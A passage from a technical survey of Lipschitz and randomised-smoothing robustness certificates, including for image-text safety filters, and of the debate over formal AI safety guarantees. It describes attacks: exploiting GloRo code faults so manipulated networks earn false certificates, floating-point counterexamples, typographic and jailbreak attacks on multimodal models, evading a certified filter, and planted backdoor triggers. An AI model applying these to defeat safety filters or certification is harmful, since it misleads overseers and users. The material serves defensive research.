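A Lipschitz certificate is easy to extend to another modality. If a model sums the scores from separate branches, each new branch adds one term to the condition on the perturbation budgets, and developers can bound each encoder on its own. The certificate is also deterministic, but it requires a small proven Lipschitz constant for every encoder, and nobody has proven one for pre-trained transformers.

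Smoothing gives usable radii for those same transformers. Xia and colleagues certified 79% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.25 with the 24-block CLIP encoder, for which a product bound would certify almost nothing. But each certificate covers one decision or one embedding, and each new modality needs its own noise and must be included in the joint analysis. Chaining the separate probability bounds is simpler but gives smaller radii, as in the example above.

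The two approaches could also support each other. The worst filter in the joint theorem switches abruptly from "safe" to "unsafe" as the image noise crosses a cut-off. A model whose score has a known Lipschitz constant cannot switch that abruptly, so the theorem's worst case is too pessimistic for such a model. Delattre and colleagues suggest using the Lipschitz constant to obtain tighter certificates.

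## Does the certificate hold for the program that runs?

The certificate theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. The usual 32-bit floating-point format, float32, keeps about seven significant digits, so a network's scores are slightly wrong, and so is a Lipschitz bound computed in the same format. The program may also contain bugs. Researchers have found false certificates caused by each of these errors.

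### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A product bound needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix, and many programs, including LiResNet's, estimate it by power iteration. For a weight matrix M, the program starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate approaches it from below. Stopping early understates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large.

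Gram iteration, from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value and makes the largest dominate the rest. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original matrix's spectral norm.

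For M = diag(3, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, and the starting vector (0.1, 1), the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 3.0003 |

Stopping power iteration after two steps makes a margin of 3 appear to certify a radius of 0.95 instead of 0.71. With ten such layers, the radius would be about 18 times too large. If the starting vector is (0, 1), power iteration in exact arithmetic returns 2 no matter how many steps it runs.

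A loose product bound may hide such an error, because a bound 100 times too large is still large enough after being understated by a factor of 18. A network built for tight certificates has a much smaller margin.

### Faults in the GloRo code

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson argue in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that GloRo's deterministic guarantee is an advantage over randomised smoothing, which researchers typically evaluate with a false-certificate rate of around 0.1%. However, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the GloRo code issue false certificates.

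One fault was in its power iteration. The code divides the vector by its length at every step and adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, each step multiplies the vector by only 10⁻¹⁰, so the added number is ten times the length. The estimate for this layer was about 6% too low.

The error can be much larger in a network designed to exploit it. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This left the product of the two spectral norms unchanged, but the code's estimate fell far below it. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the code computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images, so at least 86.8% of the certificates were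 false. A dishonest developer could publish such a model, and checking it with the GloRo code would appear to confirm its robustness.

The code also mishandled ties. When calculating the score of the "not certified" class, it should have left out only the winning class, but it left out every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores are equal, no class remains for comparison, and the code certifies the input at any radius even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks on three datasets.

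The last problem was rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal float32 numbers, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. They proved that the program never understates the Lipschitz bounds and that it certifies an output only if every score gap exceeds the radius times the matching bound. The proof takes a few standard facts about norms as axioms.

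The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions short, it truncates them to sixteen decimal places at each Gram step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots up.

Computing bounds this precisely takes time, but the program does it only once per network. This took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The program then needed about 8 milliseconds per output.

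At a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, while the GloRo code certified 95.76% with the same network. The GloRo code therefore seems accurate enough on networks that nobody has manipulated. Tobler and colleagues still consider it suitable for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

### Counterexamples to verified certificates

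The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the looseness of the bounds doesn't compensate for the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic.

Murray's search finds a point just across the decision boundary, where rounding affects the label. It then looks for a second point that has a different label and whose certified region includes the first. The search found such pairs for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks. In float32, the distances between paired points were far too small to matter for images, but in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, some were large enough to matter.

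Murray also constructed networks for which the certificates fail at ordinary radii. For MNIST, the modified network adds one million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect at the output, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses smaller differences before it computes the scores. With similar changes to all three networks, an attack disproved the certificates of 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images. The altered images had ordinary 8-bit pixel values.

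### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

To account for rounding, Murray bounds how far each layer's floating-point output can be from its exact value. Suppose this distance is at most D before a layer with weight matrix W, and the exact input to the layer has length at most r. Apart from small terms for the bias and for very tiny numbers, the distance after the layer is at most

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r.

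Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, because rounding errors depend on the size of each product and may not cancel even when the products do. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is about 0.00000006 in float32. For a layer with n inputs, κ is about (n + 1)u when (n + 1)u is small.

The proof cannot apply a Lipschitz constant directly to the floating-point network, because its scores jump from one representable number to the next. It goes from the floating-point margin at the original input to the exact margin, uses the Lipschitz constant to reach the altered input, and then returns to floating point. The certificate holds if

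M − L·ε − E > 0

for every rival class, where M is the floating-point score gap, L bounds the slope of the exact gap, and E adds the possible rounding errors at both inputs. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

Murray reports how many test images lose their certificates at a fixed radius. Dividing the extra margin by the Lipschitz constant also gives the approximate loss of radius, shown in the last column:

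| Dataset | Radius | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, float32 | Extra margin needed | Loss of radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% | 0.01 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% | 0.15 |

A network with the same hidden layers for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points, so the CIFAR-10 loss does not come from the network's size. CIFAR-10 inputs are longer vectors, which can have larger rounding errors, and the radius to certify is smaller.

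These bounds are also pessimistic. Before deployment, a developer can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 35.95% in exact arithmetic, 16.96% with the worst-case bounds and 27.52% with bounds that used the measurements. The certified accuracy of DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when Murray included float32 rounding, because DeepPoly's error terms accumulate through every product in the analysis.

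Murray's certifier rejected all the counterexamples. It also computed the CIFAR-10 spectral norms in 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding errors. Murray developed the proofs with the help of language models and checked them in Rocq, a proof assistant. Rocq cannot check whether a theorem describes the program people run, so Murray audited the definitions and theorem statements by hand. One mismatch is that TensorFlow replaces the tiniest float32 numbers with zero, which the main theorem does not cover. Murray derives slightly larger error terms that account for this, but has not yet checked them in Rocq.

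### Low precision and a bound of 1

In float16, Murray's method certifies no test images. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, n·u is 1.5, so the bound allows errors larger than the products themselves. Many processors multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which should allow much smaller error bounds. Murray leaves this case to future work.

Low precision also affects networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1. Designs such as *LipNeXt* rely on orthogonal matrices, and rounding the weights makes them slightly non-orthogonal. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each weight by up to 0.4%. For a 1,024-by-1,024 orthogonal matrix, this could raise the spectral norm from 1 to at most 1.125, and the product of the norms over 32 layers to at most 43. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, the norm would be only about 1.002 and the product about 1.07. Under the same assumption, 8-bit integer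 weights with one step size per matrix would give a product of roughly 1.7.

A developer can avoid this uncertainty by applying Gram iteration to the rounded weights and using the resulting product in place of 1. The bound then depends only on the weights in the deployed network, regardless of the precision used during training.

Quantised deployment often rounds the values between layers too, which is harder to certify. Suppose a layer rounds 1,024 values to multiples of 0.01. This moves the vector by up to 0.005 · √1,024 = 0.16, and the margin by up to 0.23 if the later layers are 1-Lipschitz. Rounding can affect both the original and the altered input, so the certificate must subtract 0.45 from the margin. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of only 0.2 to certify a radius of 36/255, so rounding at one layer could remove the certificate.

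Even float32 may be too coarse for Murray's worst-case bound on a wide 1-Lipschitz network. For a typical orthogonal matrix of width 1,024, κ‖|W|‖ is about 0.0016. With CIFAR-10 inputs of length 29, two such layers would use up a margin of 0.2. The actual error is probably far smaller, since many of the rounding errors cancel.

One can also prove how much error a system can tolerate and then choose the precision. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) does this for controllers, including ones for adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. It calculates bounds on the tolerable errors and uses them to generate fixed-point code.

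### From the image file to the encoder

A certificate for an encoder's input does not automatically cover the file a user uploads. The product rule can extend it back through any preprocessing step with a known Lipschitz constant. Clipping pixel values to a fixed range has a constant of at most 1, so it does not reduce the radius. Shrinking an image by averaging each 2-by-2 block has an ℓ2 constant of 1/2, so a radius of 0.14 at the encoder becomes 0.28 at the original resolution. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2-by-2 block has a constant of 2, which halves the radius.

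Decoding a JPEG changes the threat model. The file stores each 8-by-8 block of pixels as the strengths of 64 wave patterns, rounded to multiples of a step size. In a greyscale image, changing one strength by a step of 16 moves the pixels by 16/255 in ℓ2, before the decoder rounds the pixel values. A radius of 36/255 therefore covers a one-step change to at most five such strengths.

Different decoders can also turn the same file into slightly different pixels. If two decoders differed by one intensity level in every value of a 224-by-224 colour image, their outputs would be 1.5 apart in ℓ2, ten times the radius of 36/255. The certifier should therefore use the same decoding and resizing code as the deployed system.

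Rounding can cause the same problem inside a pipeline. Suppose a program saves a generated 256-by-256 colour image with 8-bit pixel values before the classifier reads it. Two almost identical images may fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold in every value, which would put them 1.74 apart after rounding. The classifier's certified radius around the generated image in the earlier invented pipeline is only 0.47, so this step alone would invalidate the pipeline's certificate. Passing the floating-point image directly to the classifier avoids the problem.

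### Components that change after certification

If a developer replaces one network in a pipeline, the global Lipschitz constants of the others remain valid, but the developer must bound the new network and recalculate every margin. In the invented pipeline, replacing an encoder of constant 4 with one of constant 8 raises the product from 72 to 144 and halves the certified radius at any given margin. The developer may also need to recalculate local bounds for the unchanged networks, because the new encoder can send them inputs from a different region.

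Small weight updates can compound across layers. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by a matrix of spectral norm 0.05, the layer's norm can rise by up to 0.05. For 24 layers that each had a norm of 1, the product of the norms could rise from 1 to 3.2.

A certificate can also become invalid without any change to the weights. In a classifier that compares images with texts, each new class adds a text that could match an image better than the current second-best text does. If the best text has a similarity of 0.30 and the next has 0.25, a new text with a similarity of 0.29 reduces the margin from 0.05 to 0.01.

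Even the order in which a processor adds numbers can change how a network behaves. Murray cites Szász and co-workers, who built networks with hidden behaviour that a change in summation order or numerical precision can trigger. Murray's error bounds hold for any summation order, but they do not cover processors that combine several operations in non-standard ways.

A developer can record the exact weights, class texts, preprocessing code, software versions and number format with each certificate. The system can then withhold the certificate whenever any of them differs.

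## What can a certificate add to a safety claim?

Suppose a developer has valid certificates for an image–text system, and they describe the program that actually runs. The developer would like to conclude that manipulated inputs cannot make the system cause harm. That argument needs five premises:

1. No change to this input smaller than r alters the system's decision.
2. Attackers can make only the kind of change that r measures.
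3. Their changes are smaller than r.
4. The same holds for every input an attacker might start from.
5. The decision is right for the unaltered input, and a right decision prevents the harm.

A certificate proves only the first premise. The developer has to support the others with evidence about attackers, inputs and how the decision is used. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn certification researchers that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk by leading users to expect more than a certificate provides.

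### Certified radii in pixels

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by the same amount gives an ℓ2 change about 388 times that amount. In a common robustness test, an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or 8 grey levels, which gives an ℓ2 change of up to 12.2.

| ℓ2 radius | Change to every value, in grey levels | Values that could change by one level |
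|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 650 (0.4%) |
| 36/255 | 0.09 | 1,296 (0.9%) |
| 1 | 0.66 | 65,025 (43%) |
| 12.2 | 8 | all |

*LipNeXt* reports radii of 36/255 and 1 for ImageNet. These would have to be 86 and 12 times larger, respectively, to cover the 8-level attack. Even a radius of 1 does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, because that changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73.

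The same radius allows larger changes per value in a small image. On a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, 36/255 corresponds to 0.65 grey levels per value, seven times as much as on the larger image. A claim about a certified radius therefore needs the image size and the pixel scale as well as the norm.

A bound ten times looser reduces a certified radius of 1 to 0.1, so the change allowed when it is spread evenly over all the input values drops from 0.66 to 0.07 grey levels. The number of values that could each change by one level drops by a factor of 100, because the ℓ2 length of such a change grows with the square root of that number.

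A looser bound also reduces the number of inputs with a certificate at any given radius. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 256-million-parameter version of *LipNeXt* has a certified accuracy of 35.0% at a radius of 36/255 and 18.0% at 108/255. If the bound were three times looser, only the images now certified at 108/255 would still be certified at 36/255, so certified accuracy at 36/255 would fall to 18.0%, even though the network's predictions would be the same.

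*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for small radii, calling resistance to norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. It also argues that certificates end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others soon break it, since no future attack can succeed within the certified radius. Both points seem right. If an invisible change to the input alters a model's decision, that is a reason to reject the model for such uses, but a model that resists every invisible change may still be vulnerable to visible ones.

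### Attacks outside the ball

Many attackers don't need to keep their changes small. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels takes up 0.8% of a 224-by-224 image. If it changes each colour value by half the full range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 17. A typographic attack uses lettering to mislead a model that reads text in images. Black lettering that covers 500 pixels of a white wall produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 39.

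Harmless changes can also be large. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10 grey levels, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces a change of about 15. Yang and colleagues point out that certificates exist for geometric changes such as rotations and shifts, but only for a small set of hand-designed transformations.

Certifying a much larger ball would not solve the problem, because the ball would include changes that should alter the decision. A ball large enough for lettering on any 500 pixels also contains every full repainting of a 22-by-22-pixel road sign. A classifier that kept its decision throughout that ball could not tell a small 30 speed-limit sign from an 80 sign. Certifying against stickers and lettering requires a threat model based on which parts of the image can change, as in the subsampling certificates for a limited number of altered patches.

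Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an idea of the range of attacks. They sort 65 peer-reviewed works by the attacker's main goal:

| Goal | Works |
|---|---|
| Make the model's output wrong | 20 |
| Get past its safety training | 21 |
| Take control of its behaviour | 14 |
| Corrupt its training | 11 |

One work counts towards two goals. Of the 65 works, 58 involve images or video, so certificates for images address the most studied route of attack. But the categories group attacks by goal, not by the size of the change to the input. An attacker can try to get past safety training by adding faint pixel noise, which may fall within a norm ball, or by writing an instruction in the image, which will fall outside it. Instructions hidden in audio raise the same problem.

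Text attacks can also easily exceed the budget a certificate covers, since rephrasing a prompt may replace every token. Delattre and colleagues tested their safety filter, which judges an image and a prompt together, and almost no examples had a certificate once the attacker could append five tokens, even with the image nearly unchanged.

Some attacks involve no perturbation, such as asking for harmful instructions in plain words. If the model complies, a certificate for that decision would guarantee that it also complies with slightly altered versions of the request. Corrupted training data can also plant a hidden trigger in a model. A certificate for that model can be correct and still not reveal the trigger, if activating it takes a change larger than the certified radius.

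### Attackers choose their starting point

The largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. The remaining 77.6% of images consist of 59.0% that the model misclassifies without any attack and 18.6% that it classifies correctly but without a certificate. Some of those uncertified correct predictions may be robust. The 77.6% is therefore not the share of images on which an attack succeeds.

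Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it doesn't measure how often a model will withstand attackers, who can look for images with weak predictions. Suppose a filter has certificates for 99% of harmful test images. An attacker who picks 300 harmful images at random from that set has a 95% chance of including at least one without a certificate. An attacker with access to the weights can compute the certificates and concentrate on the images that lack them.

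The developer can reduce this problem by computing certificates while the system is running. Suppose the filter lets an image through only if the verdict "safe" has a certified radius of at least r. An attacker takes an image that the filter flags as unsafe and changes it by less than r. If the altered image had a certificate for "safe", every image within r of it would also get that verdict, including the original. But the filter flags the original, so the altered image cannot have the certificate, and the filter blocks it.

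This argument applies to any starting image that the filter flags. A low certified share then causes false alarms rather than missed attacks, because the filter also blocks harmless images that lack a certificate. Harmful images that the filter misclassifies as safe before any change can still get through.

A Lipschitz certificate makes this practical because it needs only one run of the network. The smoothed filter by Delattre and colleagues could not use the same rule with 10,000 noisy copies. It flags a pair when more than 0.0046% of the copies are unsafe, but even if none of the 10,000 are, the 99% upper confidence bound on that share is 0.046%. No input could therefore be certified "safe". Their certificates cover only "unsafe" verdicts on the examples they test.

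A blocked image may be an attack or a harmless image that is difficult for the filter, and we cannot tell which from the missing certificate. This appears to be the "paradox of detection without distinction" that Cullen and colleagues list among the gaps in current research.

### Verdicts, answers and actions

A filter is a good candidate for certification because it has only two verdicts and one of them leads directly to a safety measure, but certifying it may establish little about the assistant behind it. Delattre and colleagues varied the rate at which their filter replaces appended tokens with random ones. At a rate of 25%, they certified 71% of the examples, with an average budget of about 3 appended tokens. At 100%, they certified only 41%, but the average budget rose to 8 tokens, apparently the largest they tested.

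At a rate of 100%, the filter cannot read anything the attacker appends. Its verdict is then very stable, even when the attacker adds a harmful request to the end of a harmless prompt. The assistant could still follow that request if it receives the full prompt, so the developer needs evidence that the filter reads everything the assistant acts on.

Open-ended answers are harder to certify. One could certify that every word of an answer stays the same, but this would rule out harmless rewording and would also preserve a harmful answer. What matters is whether the answer causes harm, which is hard to define because the same advice can help one person and injure another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, acknowledges that defining harmful advice for a chatbot would require a very detailed model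 of the world.

A requirement for the whole system may be easier to define than one for each component. For example, "correctly recognises every object" has no complete formal definition, but a formal safety requirement for a self-driving car can limit how the car moves near other road users. A certificate for the car's image classifier would then matter only through the classifier's effect on steering and braking.

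Systems that act over many steps also need many certificates, because each action changes the system's next input. If each decision independently has a 99% chance of having a certificate, only about 37% of 100-step runs have one at every step. An attacker may also be able to change the input at each step.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and that an attacker may be better at finding them. They cite ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they credit to better theory.

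They conclude that developers of dangerous systems should have to present a safety case with quantifiable guarantees. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Co-author Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

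"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes guarantees with three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check. Strong guarantees require Level 8 or above.

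As a proof, a Lipschitz certificate fits Level 9 of this scheme well. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and within the certified ball that bound is zero. Searching for adversarial examples with gradients is closer to Level 5, which uses the system's internal states to look for failures. But the certificate's world model contains only small changes to one input, and its specification requires only that the label stay the same. A better verifier would certify a larger radius without extending the world model or the specification.

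Critics of formal guarantees focus on this gap between the model and the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by a co-author of the proposal, quotes an example from the critic Andrew Dickson. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance lander, but their proof did not cover the physical landing on Mars or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson argues that proofs about AI will likewise apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world.

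Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says one proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

Defenders of the approach reply that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A guarantee can also bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. Agustin Martinez Suñe makes the same point in reply to Dickson, who had described advocates of the approach as expecting failure rates of 0%.

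With norm balls, this reply works for sensor noise, because engineers can measure the noise and choose a ball that safely overestimates it. It doesn't work for lettering on an image, because a ball large enough to be sound would also contain images with different meanings. A sound model of that attack has to describe lettering more precisely, and the classifier then needs a certificate for that description.

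People are harder still to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A guarantee about an assistant's advice would need something like this, because the harm depends on how people respond.

The defence also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer backup if observations depart from the model. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That seems too strong, since every guarantee depends on assumptions that monitoring might check. A monitor can detect that a camera has become noisier than the model allows, but it usually can't measure how far an attacker has moved an image, because it doesn't have the original to compare.

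The critics' objection to robustness certificates therefore applies mainly to the threat model and to the link between a label and harm, and does not undermine the proof for inputs inside the ball. The proponents are also right that failed attacks, however many, cannot replace that proof.

### Sensor noise

A certificate can support a strong claim about random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the certified radius. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels to every value of a 224-by-224 image. The ℓ2 length of this noise is about 15, more than 100 times a certified radius of 36/255. But random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the decision fastest, and we can use the Lipschitz constant to prove how rare this is.

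The developer runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and estimates the median margin of the original class. At least half of all possible noisy copies have this margin or more. Let r be the certified radius for that margin and s the standard deviation of the noise. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of noisy copies within a distance r of that half is at least Φ(r/s), and all of these copies keep the same label.

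If r is 36/255 and s is 10/255, then r/s is 3.6, so at most 0.016% of noisy copies, or about one in 6,300, can change the decision. A bound ten times looser would reduce r/s to 0.36 and raise the limit to about 36%, which is too high to be useful.

This result depends on how well the noise model describes the camera, and the estimate of the median needs its own confidence bound. A dirty lens, a dead row of pixels or an attacker who controls the noise would violate the assumptions. Within these limits, the result is a claim about failure rate that engineers can use.

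### A certified component

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees for only some modules of a system still reduce how much people have to control actively. A certified filter could be one of these modules.

Suppose a system blocks a request if either of two filters flags it. If each filter misses 1% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 0.01% of them get past both. Dalrymple and colleagues use this kind of calculation to illustrate how a safety case can combine evidence. An attacker can break the independence assumption by searching for one input that fools both filters.

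A certificate removes the need for that assumption in some cases. If one filter flags an image with a certified radius of 0.14, no smaller pixel change can make that filter miss it, no matter how the other filter responds. The safety case can then make exactly this claim and use other evidence for larger changes, rewritten text, and images without certificates. It must also show that a flag blocks the request.

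Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general version of this approach, which breaks a proof for the whole system into smaller proofs about its components. This is difficult because some AI components have no formal specification of their own. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work that infers contracts between components, which are conditions each component must satisfy for the others to work. One such contract could be "The label stays the same for any pixel change below 0.14."

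### Comparing models

Certified accuracy can also help a developer choose between models, provided that the norm, radius, test images and preprocessing are the same. On CIFAR-100, *LipNeXt* lists these percentages for two networks of similar size:

| Network | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, 236 million parameters | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |

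LipNeXt has the higher proven accuracy at 36/255, but the two networks are tied at 108/255. Reporting accuracy at only one radius would hide this difference. The better choice may depend on which size of input change matters in the intended use. Cullen and colleagues say that practitioners still lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes.

The table compares only proven robustness, so it doesn't show which network is actually more robust. If one network's certified accuracy exceeded the other's accuracy under attack at the same radius, the first network would be more robust on those test images.
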